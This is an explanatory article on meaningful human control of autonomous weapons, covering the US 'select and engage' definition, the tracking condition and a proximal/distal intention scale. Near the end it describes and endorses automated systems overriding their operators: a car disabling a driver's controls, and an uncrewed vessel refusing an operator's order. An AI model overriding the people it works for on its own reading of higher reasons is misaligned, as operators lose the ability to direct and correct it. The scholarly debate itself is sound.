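# Designing weapons systems to track human commanders' intentions and moral reasons

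## Autonomous weapons, chains of command and the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person switches it on, can select a target and attack it with no further human action. Since about 2012, philosophers, engineers, lawyers, soldiers and diplomats have argued over whether and how people can stay in control of such weapons. One proposal is to design the weapon so that its behaviour follows the intentions and moral reasons of the people responsible for it. The proposal is hard to understand without knowing how these weapons differ from older ones, how armed forces give orders, and what the law of war requires of an attack.

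### The "select and engage" test

Much of the debate uses the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon. The department's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets" with no further input from an operator. Selecting means identifying a particular target, or a specific group of targets, for attack, and engaging means attacking it. As Human Rights Watch (2023) observed, the department kept its 2012 definition and only dropped the word "human" before "operator". The definition may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

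Under this test, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who picks the target. The weapon's sophistication is irrelevant, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, also notes. A crude device can therefore qualify, while a very sophisticated missile can fail to.

When a submarine's crew fires a guided torpedo at an enemy ship they have chosen, the torpedo steers itself to the hull. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, hold that humans made the moral decision when the torpedo left the vessel, and that the torpedo only carries it out. In US terminology, the torpedo is semi-autonomous because it attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

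A naval mine is harder to classify. Suppose its makers have programmed it to explode when it detects a certain acoustic signature, the pattern of sound that a ship gives off. Unless the signature is specific enough to match only one ship, people have chosen a type of ship, but nobody has chosen the particular ship that sets the mine off. The American directive does not cover mines, but its rule for other weapons can be applied to this case. Under that rule, a particular formation of tanks counts as a "specific target group" that an operator can select, but a model of tank does not. By the same logic, a type of ship would not count either.

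A ship's last line of defence against missiles fully passes the test. Once the crew switches it on, it detects incoming missiles and fires at them automatically, because they may arrive too fast for a person to respond. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with supervised defences of this kind on ships, vehicles or bases, and noted that they had been in service for decades without much controversy. Although nobody approves each shot, the crew watches the system and can turn it off, it guards a small area of airspace, and its targets are missiles.

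So a yes-or-no test puts very different weapons in the same category. Van Diggelen and colleagues add the case of an unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat. "Threat" leaves far more to the vessel's interpretation than an acoustic signature does. They conclude that no sharp boundary exists between carrying out a human decision and making one, and that experts have to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders. This degree of freedom is a more useful measure of human control than a yes-or-no test.

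Whether a weapon chooses its own targets depends on what its operators permit as well as what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone from the American firm Anduril. It can reportedly fly a whole mission alone, yet the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. The article also describes how that decision could pass to the machines. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, sighted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The question is then whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. If it does, the drones rather than the brigade are arguably choosing the targets, although nobody has changed the software or the order.

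Van Diggelen and colleagues list practical reasons for armed forces to want this kind of independence. The enemy may jam the radio link or the terrain may block it, events may move too fast for remote control, and there may be more machines than people to steer them. Jamming already shapes weapons in use. According to Just Security, in February 2025 Russia fielded the V2U, an armed drone that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets where jamming has cut off any operator. In all these situations the person in charge cannot steer the weapon, so any control has to come by other means.

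### Commanders, operators and their orders

A commander has authority over an operation, decides its purpose and limits, and is accountable for it. An operator activates, supervises or directs a particular weapon. On a small mission one person may be both, but usually a long chain of people lies between the decision to fight and the shot. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides this chain into 24 stages, starting with the political decision to go to war. Horowitz and Scharre describe a squad about to enter a building. A senior commander has set the rules for opening fire, a local commander has authorised the mission, and each soldier in the doorway has a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. Each of them controls different things and has a different amount of time to think. Because control is divided in this way, blame is hard to assign when something goes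 wrong, which ethicists call the problem of many hands.

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. It guides subordinates when their orders no longer fit the situation. For example, a lieutenant ordered to cross a certain bridge might arrive to find it gone. A lieutenant who knows that the purpose was to get medical supplies to the far bank by nightfall will know to look for a ford rather than wait until morning for engineers. Armies that practise mission command, in which superiors say what to achieve and why but let subordinates decide how, depend on such statements.

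Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and against what a force may use its weapons. They can be stricter than the law, for instance by forbidding a patrol to fire first at a target that it could lawfully attack. The commander's intent gives subordinates a goal, and the rules limit how they may pursue it. The American directive refers to both in defining an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A weapon with no mechanical fault can therefore still fail by doing something its commander did not intend.

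### What the law asks of an attack

Three duties in the law of armed conflict come up often in this debate, and they apply to every weapon, autonomous or not. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians and never to target civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires an attacker to take steps to limit civilian casualties, such as rechecking the target, choosing a smaller weapon or calling off the attack.

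Distinction and proportionality are simple to state but can be very hard to apply. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell an American colonel's account of a situation in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. Each option strikes a different balance between the soldiers' safety, the safety of possible civilians and the threat from the fighters, and the two principles give little guidance on which to choose.

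People disputed from the start whether a machine could ever do this weighing. In a 2011 doctrine note, the British Ministry of Defence held that a machine's attack without human authorisation would be "entirely legal" if its controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles, though the ministry expected proportionality and distinction to be particularly difficult problems for a machine to solve. The British campaign group Article 36 objected to the word "solve". Its *Killer Robots* (2013) argues that nobody can say where the tipping point between civilian harm and military advantage lies, so finding it takes a moral judgment each time. It also argues that the law draws its force from people who are free to break it and choose to comply. The first argument is stronger because it identifies a definite difficulty for engineers, since a requirement with no agreed threshold is hard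 to build to and hard to test.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons often describe the human role by its place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after the weapon is activated. The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to the American categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The torpedo is semi-autonomous, the ship's missile defence is human-supervised, and the mine is in effect fully autonomous.

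The vocabulary is handy, but it describes a person's position in the system, not how much control that person has. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of someone in a room whose task is to press a button, which fires a weapon, whenever a light bulb comes on. This person is in the loop for every shot but has almost no control over any of them. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends on sensors and computers for everything he or she knows about the target, and may have only seconds to act. Horowitz and Scharre still regard the pilot as in control, because the pilot combines that information with knowledge of the weapon, the likely targets and the wider situation to judge whether the attack is lawful and appropriate. The pilot might find a reason to hold fire, which the person watching the light bulb has no way to do.

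Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which introduced the idea of tracking to this debate, argue that a person can be present and able to intervene yet influence only the less important parts of what happens, or lack the information or options to do any good. A person can also have real causal power but be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or misunderstand what the machine can do. Putting somebody in that position can make matters worse. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a person who is given a moral decision without the time or knowledge to make it becomes the scapegoat for faults in the design. A crew on the loop that has thought carefully about when to switch on its missile defence may well have more control than a person in the loop who presses the button.

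### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in its April 2013 paper on British policy. The government had assured Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. The group replied that this promised very little, since some human will always set some of the parameters of a weapon's mission. It asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks" and named three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The same month, the group hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition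 that wants a ban (Article 36, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, 2013).

The phrase soon reached the United Nations, where meaningful human control became a major theme in May 2014, when states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their first talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Its meaning also became vaguer. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed in 2014 that people were leaving off "over individual attacks", so that some meant control over weapon systems and others meant control over certain functions within them. This vagueness was useful because it left room for negotiation. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for delegates by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, rests the idea on two premises that most people accept: that a machine using force with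 no human control at all is unacceptable, and that pressing "fire" at a computer's prompting, without awareness, is not really control. Everything between those two points was left for negotiation, and the word "meaningful" mainly signalled that this had yet to happen. Negotiation has been slow. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Jurist, in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), attributed the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

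Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out three worries behind the phrase. One is that machines will fail to make the distinctions the law demands, and that more civilians will die as a result. This prediction about technology could turn out to be false. The US government argued in a 2018 paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and put civilians at less risk.

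The second worry is that leaving a human being's life or death to a machine is wrong in itself, however accurate or advanced the machine is. The Holy See, among others, holds this view.

The third is that nobody will be answerable. If a weapon picks a wrong target by itself, the commander did not choose that target and the programmer did not know about it. Horowitz and Scharre cite a case from the 2003 Iraq War, in which American Patriot air defences mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. Governments can name somebody in advance to take the blame, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that blaming a person who lacked the relevant knowledge and control would be unfair, and that courts would find it hard to enforce.

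The three worries call for different remedies. Better sensors and software might resolve the first without helping with the other two. The second, in its strictest form, rules out every design in which a machine selects human targets. In a milder form, it applies only to decisions that originate in the machine, so it might not apply to a weapon that faithfully carried out human decisions.

Much therefore depends on whether a weapon can be both autonomous and under human control. Human Rights Watch (2016) rules this out by definition for fully autonomous weapons, which it describes as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a highly autonomous system can remain under human control if, among other things, it meets their tracking condition, which requires its behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant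 people and to the relevant facts. It remains to be asked whether anyone can build a weapon that follows its commander's reasons when the commander is not steering it.

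## What it means for a weapon to track human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the tracking condition from a 1998 account by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza of when a person is responsible for an ordinary action. This section starts with that account because the argument about weapons treats the weapon as part of the process by which a person decides and acts.

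### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible for what they do even if everything they do has ordinary causes. When a person hands a decision to a machine, a compatibilist can ask whether the whole process, including the machine, gave that person the right kind of control. Some of their opponents tie responsibility to a special human power to escape causation, which might seem to imply that the person is no longer responsible once a machine makes the decision.

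Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control. It requires the process that leads to the action to be reason-responsive, meaning that if there were strong reasons to act differently, the person would recognise and act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. The process must also be the person's own.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) divides responsiveness to reasons into being receptive to them and being able to react to them. Suppose someone with agoraphobia sees a person in the street who needs rescue. Helping would carry no serious risk, and the agoraphobic knows it is the right thing to do, but the phobia makes going outside extremely difficult. The agoraphobic is receptive to the reason to help but cannot react to it. The test for responsiveness concerns how the process works, just as asking whether a glass would break if it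 fell is a question about the glass.

Brainwashing is the standard example of a process that is not the person's own. People make a process their own by seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, has accepted the result and cannot blame it on the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their tracing condition on this half of the theory and their tracking condition on the other half. The tracing condition requires at least one human involved in designing or using a system to understand what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

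To move the argument from people to weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on philosophers who hold that the mind extends into the tools a person uses. The argument needs only the weaker claim that a tool can be part of how someone carries out a decision, which is uncontroversial for a rifle. A commander acts through staff, software, sensors and munitions, and has the kind of control that grounds responsibility if that whole chain responds to reasons. Otherwise the weapon resembles the phobia, because the commander's reasons cannot change what happens.

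### Nozick's two conditionals

"Responds to reasons" is still vague, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a more precise test from Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge. Nozick wanted to explain why a belief can be true and well founded without being knowledge. In their example, a television viewer watches Roger Federer come close to beating Rafael Nadal in a Wimbledon final, then goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster switches to last year's final between the same players. The viewer returns to see Federer serving for the match, concludes that he has won and turns the set off. Play later resumes and Federer does win.

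The viewer was right, and had good grounds, but did not know that Federer had won. If Federer had lost, the viewer would still have believed that he won. Nozick therefore adds two requirements to true belief, that the person would not believe the claim if it were false and would believe it if it were true. A belief that meets both requirements tracks the truth, much as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature.

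Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a commander who relies on some system to find out whether children are present at a target:

- If children were not present, and the commander used the system to find out, it would not indicate that children are present.
- If children were present, and the commander used the system to find out, it would indicate that they are.

A sensor that always raises the alarm satisfies the second conditional but fails the first, while a dead sensor does the reverse. The phrase "if it were the case" matters because logicians count a plain "if children are present, the sensor reports them" as true whenever no children are there, so a dead sensor would pass at any site without children. The subjunctive version concerns what the sensor would do if children were present, even if they never have been.

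Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think software that works with probabilities can still qualify, as long as somebody sets a reasonable threshold for how reliable it has to be.

### Following the facts and following the reasons

The condition requires the system to detect whether children are present, and also to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and put them into effect. Suppose the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives. They may be a lawful target, so the commander's reasons change, and the system's behaviour should change too.

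A weapon can respond to its commanders' reasons but not to the facts that matter to those reasons, or the reverse. Suppose a ship's missile defence tells friend from foe by the model of the missile, and an enemy has bought a model that the ship's allies also use. The system is set to stop enemy missiles and spare friendly ones, as the crew intends, and it would stand down at once if they wished. But because it identifies missiles by model instead of by who fired them, it mistakes the enemy's missile for a friendly one and lets it through.

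Suppose a drone with faultless sensors is on its way to destroy a bridge before an enemy column can cross, and the column surrenders. The drone's cameras record the surrender, but the drone destroys the bridge anyway because nothing in its design treats a surrender as a reason to spare the bridge.

Whether a system tracks the facts also depends on who is using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a cockpit gauge that always shows 10 per cent more fuel than the tank holds. A crew that knows about the error can correct for it, so for them the gauge tracks the fuel. A new crew that doesn't know will misread it. By the same logic, a weapon could stop tracking when a different unit takes it over, even if the weapon itself hasn't changed.

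The tracking condition is modest in one respect, because a machine has to respond only to the reasons that matter where it operates and needs no general capacity for moral understanding. An automated car can be under meaningful human control without being able to comply with the laws of war. Designers can also simplify the surroundings, for example by giving automated cars separate lanes so that they never meet a cyclist.

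Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged in 2018 that the robotic systems of the time could not follow the reasoning that international law requires about necessity, distinction and proportionality. They argued that these systems also could not adjust to the confusion of a battlefield, where a weapon has to distinguish civilians from civilians who appear to have joined the fighting. A robot that decided by itself to attack in such a place would be outside meaningful human control. They left open the possibility that future weapons might do better if people confined them to the right kinds of operation.

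### Reliability, obedience, causal control and goodness

Tracking is different from reliability, though the two are easy to confuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take an example from the computer scientist Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a program learns to sort photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and gets new pictures right every time. The program had learned to detect snow, which was in most of the wolf photographs but not in the husky photographs, so it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

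The classifier had a perfect record but was not tracking wolves, which would require it to tell wolves from huskies in many settings, both snowy and green. A weapon could have the same fault. A target recogniser trained on pictures of missile launchers under camouflage nets might pass every trial on a bare test range, then mistake an orchard netted against birds for a launcher. A good record is evidence of tracking only to the extent that the trials varied the things that could mislead the machine.

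Obeying orders is also different from tracking reasons. The drone at the bridge did exactly what it was ordered to do, but it followed only the near intention, to destroy the bridge, and missed the purpose behind it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, developed the tracking condition with such differences in mind, and their proximity scale orders reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about machines in general, that a system can track near reasons perfectly and still fail to track distant ones.

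A system can also act against its user's wishes and remain under human control. In Kozlovski's example, an automated car should stop at a stop sign that most drivers ignore, even if its passenger would happily roll through it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow this because their definition requires only that the reasons be human, and they may belong to designers, legislators or policy-makers. A weapon that did not fire on a hospital its operator had selected could be tracking the reasons of whoever put hospitals on a protected list.

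Tracking differs from causal control, which is the ability to make things happen. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classic engineering theories of control, which focus on the operational link between a controller and a machine. Tracking concerns whether the machine's behaviour stays aligned with the controller's reasons and changes when they do. A person who presses a button whenever a bulb lights up has a causal link to every shot, but their reasons do not affect any of them. A commander cut off by jamming might still have a weapon that tracks their reasons, if its design allowed for the reasons likely to matter.

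A system can also track bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They hold that the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons, even though they are wrong, and to the features of the battlefield that she wants it to respond to. The attack is a deliberate crime, and she is plainly to blame for it. Meaningful human control, as they define it, is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

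### Which reasons are relevant?

The definition requires a weapon to track the *relevant* moral reasons, and someone has to decide which reasons those are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this brings norms and values into the definition. People who agree that a weapon must track these reasons can still disagree about whether a particular weapon does, because they disagree about morality. With automated cars, they might disagree about whether a car should follow drivers' unwritten conventions as well as the traffic rules. In war, they might disagree about how much risk soldiers must accept to spare civilians.

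"Reasons" can mean motivating reasons, which move a person to act, or normative reasons, which count in favour of an action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* restates an argument that tracking has to concern normative reasons, since a machine that responds only to whatever moves its user is not under meaningful control in the sense the theory needs. The example of the agoraphobic supports this argument. Fear moves the agoraphobic, who fails to act on the good reason to help. If tracking a person's actual motives were enough, the phobia would meet the tracking requirement.

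This is hard to reconcile with the unlawful attack, where the weapon counts as tracking human reasons because it follows a commander's bad ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to want both results, and their use of the word "relevant" obscures the fact that the results conflict.

Tracking normative reasons alone also causes problems. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells an automated car to drive to a casino, where he means to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse. If someone told the car to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge, however, refusing would seem quite sensible. The case for obeying a bad choice is weaker with weapons, because other people die as a result. But if a weapon overrode its commander whenever its software computed a better reason, it would be odd to say that the commander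 was in control.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* raises a further problem about blame. On many consequentialist theories, whatever makes the world better is a reason for everyone. A reason of this kind that a weapon tracks belongs to the programmer as much as to the commander, so tracking cannot show which of them is responsible. A defender of the tracking condition can use the tracing condition to assign responsibility instead, but tracking then contributes less to an account of responsibility than its origins in guidance control would suggest.

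Agreeing on the relevant reasons might not settle what to do either. Kozlovski uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither may be better, yet it would be strange to call them exactly equal and toss a coin. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and argues that existing proposals for tracking do not deal with it. The soldiers facing gunmen on the roof of an Afghan apartment building may have faced the same problem. If no common measure could rank the reasons behind their three options, somebody would still have to choose, even if a weapon tracked every one of those reasons.

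### How much responsiveness is enough?

Fischer and Ravizza require responsiveness in a "sufficiently" broad range of circumstances, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require it on a "sufficient" number of occasions. Neither pair gives a figure. One reply is that tracking comes in degrees, as *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* assumes, and that the required level depends on the setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, for example, would expect more responsiveness to a user's distress from a robot in health care than from one in a shop.

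That reply is partly right, since lawyers work with standards such as "reasonable care" that contain no number. But courts have clarified what "reasonable care" means through many cases, and they have decided hardly any about autonomous weapons.

A single figure for how often a weapon responds correctly could also mislead, because it doesn't show how wide a range of situations it covers. A weapon that is right 99 times in 100 on the open sea might do far worse in a harbour full of fishing boats. Researchers can measure some of this. *CARE Drive* (2026), for instance, offers a way to check whether the decisions of AI driving models change systematically in response to explicit human reasons. Such measurements can show how responsive a system is, but people still have to decide what level to accept.

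How closely a weapon must track human reasons depends on what the control is for. In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, Davidovic (2023) complains that people who call for human control seldom state its purpose. She lists five: safety and precision, responsibility and accountability, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and the stability of institutions. Although she is writing about the wider debate, her list shows why no single threshold for tracking suits every purpose. If the purpose is safety, the right amount of human involvement is whatever works best in practice, but if it is dignity, most accounts require a human to be the final link before a death, however well the machine tracks human reasons.

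### Does everything pass, or nothing?

The unlawful attack also raises the worry that almost any weapon might meet the tracking condition if its commander cares about little enough. Suppose a commander scatters mines across a valley and does not care who steps on them. The mines respond to pressure, which is the only thing this commander wants them to respond to. By the reasoning that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply to the unlawful attack, the mines track the commander's reasons. The same mines would fail the condition if a scrupulous commander laid them and wanted them to stop only soldiers.

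The callous commander got the result she intended and deserves the blame. Control over a weapon does not guarantee that its commander is good. But tracking also depends on what the weapon would do if her reasons changed. If she had a change of heart an hour after laying the mines, they would go on exploding, so on a strict reading they fail to track her reasons.

But if she had changed her mind an hour earlier, she would not have laid the mines. Before launch, practically every weapon responds to reasons, because the person holding it does. After launch, mines, shells and bullets respond to none. The condition therefore distinguishes one weapon from another only if it specifies the period in which a change of reasons must be able to make a difference, and the 2018 paper does not specify one. A bullet is in flight so briefly that little can change, whereas a mine can lie in the ground for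 years. The most defensible version of the condition would be stricter the longer a weapon acts alone.

Wood (2026), by contrast, argues that tracking is too strict a requirement for control. An office thermostat set to 72 degrees Fahrenheit tracks no moral reasons, yet it is under its user's control. If the room is too cold for a visiting colleague with a medical condition, the user has been forgetful but has not lost control of the thermostat. Similarly, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air is criminally negligent but still controls the rifle. Wood adds that international law does not require weapons to be able to track reasons, and that people control weapons by knowing their limits and deciding where, when and against what to use them.

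The legal point is correct about devices, since the law's duties fall on attackers. But attackers must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and they can do that only if some part of the system of people and machines can respond.

Whether the thermostat meets the tracking condition depends largely on what counts as the system. Kozlovski notes that the theory uses "system" to include the people and institutions around a machine. An owner who can turn the dial is therefore part of the system, and can change the temperature in response to the colleague's illness. The device alone fails the condition, as would nearly every weapon ever made, so applying the condition only to devices would be an absurd test of control.

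Wood anticipates this and supposes that the owner can reach the dial only early in the morning. After that, nothing in the office can respond to the colleague's condition. Wood still calls this control, because the owner could have thought ahead. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, it seems not to be control, because the owner's reasons no longer affect what happens to the colleague. The disagreement is almost entirely about the word "control" in the case of an office thermostat, but for a weapon that flies for hours after its last instruction, it is about whether a commander's foresight can replace the weapon's ability to respond.

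## Proximal and distal intentions, and what to do when they conflict

To make a drone spare the bridge once the enemy column has surrendered, a designer needs a way to distinguish an immediate order from the larger aim it serves, and a rule for what the weapon should do when the two conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offered both, but for automated cars, and took the distinction from philosophers of action.

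### Intentions near to the act and far from it

The modern discussion starts with Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which separates three uses of the word: intending to do something in the future, acting with a further intention, and doing something intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates all three with the writing of the entry itself. The writer intends to finish the entry by the end of the month, is typing with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence, and is typing the words intentionally.

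Anscombe thought that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, and that the answers form a series. In her example, a man moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply, and fills the supply with poisoned water to kill the people inside. Each step gives the intention behind the one before it. If he had not known about the poison, his arm would have moved in the same way, but the series would have stopped at filling the supply.

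Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, explains that people settle many things in advance, and that their distal intentions are usually parts of larger plans, which help them coordinate their own activities over time and with other people's. Intentions therefore have to be consistent with one another in a way that desires do not. Someone who knows there is only time today to play basketball or finish a paper can sensibly want to do both, but it would be irrational to intend to do both.

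Bratman's requirement applies to the intentions of one person. An operator and a commander can each have consistent intentions and still intend incompatible things, so an armed force should expect such conflicts.

The terms come from Mele's *Springs of Action* (1992). A proximal intention is about what to do now, such as engaging or sparing a particular contact. A distal intention is about a later or larger aim, such as protecting a convoy, and it shapes many smaller choices.

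Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, went beyond individual plans and argued that rules and norms are also reasons for action. He thought they work by supplying what he called exclusionary reasons, which Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, defines as reasons not to act for certain other reasons. In one of Raz's examples, an officer orders a soldier named Jeremy to take a tradesman's van, and a friend gives Jeremy weighty arguments against it. Jeremy admits that the friend may be right but thinks the decision is not his to make. The order bars Jeremy from acting on his friend's arguments rather than outweighing them.

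Himma (2024) replies in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* that Jeremy could reach the same result by treating the order as a very heavy reason, which only something exceptional, such as preventing a gross injustice, could outweigh. Engineers face a similar choice between a machine in which a higher rule switches off every competing reason, which makes it predictable, and one that weighs reasons against each other, which allows exceptions but leaves more to the machine's judgment.

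Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also borrow the phrase "accordion effect" from Donald Davidson, using it to mean that one action can have many nested explanations. But in Davidson's *Agency*, which credits the phrase to Joel Feinberg, it means that a description of an action can expand to include the action's consequences, not its reasons. Anscombe's series is therefore a better model for nested reasons. In one of Davidson's examples, an officer presses a button to ring for tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer sank the ship, although he didn't intend to. So what a weapon does can be a person's action even if the weapon tracked none of that person's intentions.

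### The proximity scale

All these reasons fall on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale. The intention to brake or steer left is at the near end, plans such as driving home are further away, and norms and values are furthest. The reasons of drivers and other users tend to be towards the near end, while those of governments, which act through laws, tend to be towards the far end. The scale is continuous, and only the relative position of two reasons matters.

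How proximal or distal a reason is depends on its timing and complexity. A proximal reason usually comes just before the behaviour and cannot be broken down into simpler reasons. A distal reason usually comes earlier and takes effect only through more proximal ones. For example, someone driving carries out a plan to go home through intentions to turn or change speed. The person with the plan does not have to form these smaller intentions. A train passenger plans to arrive at a certain time but leaves the speed to the driver.

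A delay does not change which intentions are more proximal. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a vehicle on Mars that responds to someone on Earth about 14 minutes late. The intention to steer away from a crater is still closer to the vehicle's behaviour than the plan for the day's exploration, because the plan affects the behaviour through the steering. This makes the distinction useful for weapons, which may attack hours after the last order. But an order may remain the most proximal reason even after the facts behind it have changed, such as when a contact surrenders in the six hours after an operator orders an attack on it.

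Time and complexity can also imply different positions on the scale. The legal ban on attacking people who have surrendered belongs at the distal end, yet it is simpler than most battle plans and applies at the moment of firing. A reason's generality seems to affect its position more than time or complexity does. The scale does not measure importance, so the claim that distal reasons should take priority over proximal ones needs a separate argument.

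### The Tesla that obeyed its driver

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S driving on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, went under the trailer of a lorry that had turned left across its path, and the car's driver died. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had allowed him to disengage from driving for long periods. According to EHS Today (2017), a workplace safety magazine, he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

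Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the car responded well to its driver's proximal intentions. It would have slowed if he had braked, and turned if he had steered. When he set the cruising speed to 74 miles per hour about two minutes before the crash, the car kept to it. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car failed to respond to that intention because it did not detect the lorry and had not detected earlier that he was in no position to intervene. They conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more human control, because better automation could have served the driver's larger aim of arriving safely.

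They also suggest that the car could have slowed down and stopped once its driver ignored the warnings. The NTSB's full report shows that the car already had a similar procedure. After a visual warning, two chimes and a final visual warning, Autopilot would stop the car in its lane and turn on the hazard lights. But the driver could restart the sequence just by resting his hands on the wheel. The designers had provided for the distal aim, but they made the safeguard depend on a signal that a driver could give without watching the road. A weapon that required its operator to press a key every few minutes to confirm supervision would have the same weakness.

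### Two rules for conflicts

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio then give a simple algorithm for a highly automated car, using technology that they admit is still imaginary:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal reason.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that rule 1 allows.

They illustrate it with two drivers. Lucy dislikes the autopilot and drives herself home through thick fog. The car lets her because none of the more distal reasons forbids it. When a wreck appears in her lane, her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her own plan to get home safely, so the car overrides her and swerves. John comes to the same wreck and wants to drive past, although he has a duty to stop and help. His car overrides his plan for the sake of the crash victims by disabling the wheel and pedals, pulling over and calling the emergency services.

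Under these rules, the most distal reason that bears on a choice always takes priority, because no more distal reason can exclude it. More proximal reasons can only settle what it leaves open. A distal reason therefore works like an order as Raz describes it, excluding conflicting reasons whatever their weight. Plans as Bratman describes them are less rigid, because they resist reconsideration only to some extent.

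Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe this policy as favouring safety and society's rules over individual freedom. They note that other algorithms could give users more control by ranking some proximal reasons above distal ones, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

### A vessel guarding a convoy

A hypothetical example shows how the rules would work for a weapon. An armed, uncrewed vessel is escorting five supply ships through a strait where small boats have attacked earlier convoys. An operator on one of the supply ships supervises the vessel, and a commander ashore has planned the passage. The table lists the reasons from most proximal to most distal.

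| Reason | Who sets it | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The operator | Attack or spare a particular boat now |
| Plan | The commander | Get the convoy through, stay close to it and destroy boats that attack it |
| Rules of engagement | The commander's superiors | Fire only on boats that have shown hostile intent |
| Law of armed conflict | States | Never target civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful |

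Suppose a boat fires a few shots at the convoy and speeds away, and the operator orders the vessel to chase and sink it. The plan forbids pursuit, because the retreat may be a trick to draw the escort away. Rule 1 excludes the operator's order, so the vessel stays with the convoy. This is the right result, since the operator's job is to protect the convoy and chasing the boat would put the convoy at risk.

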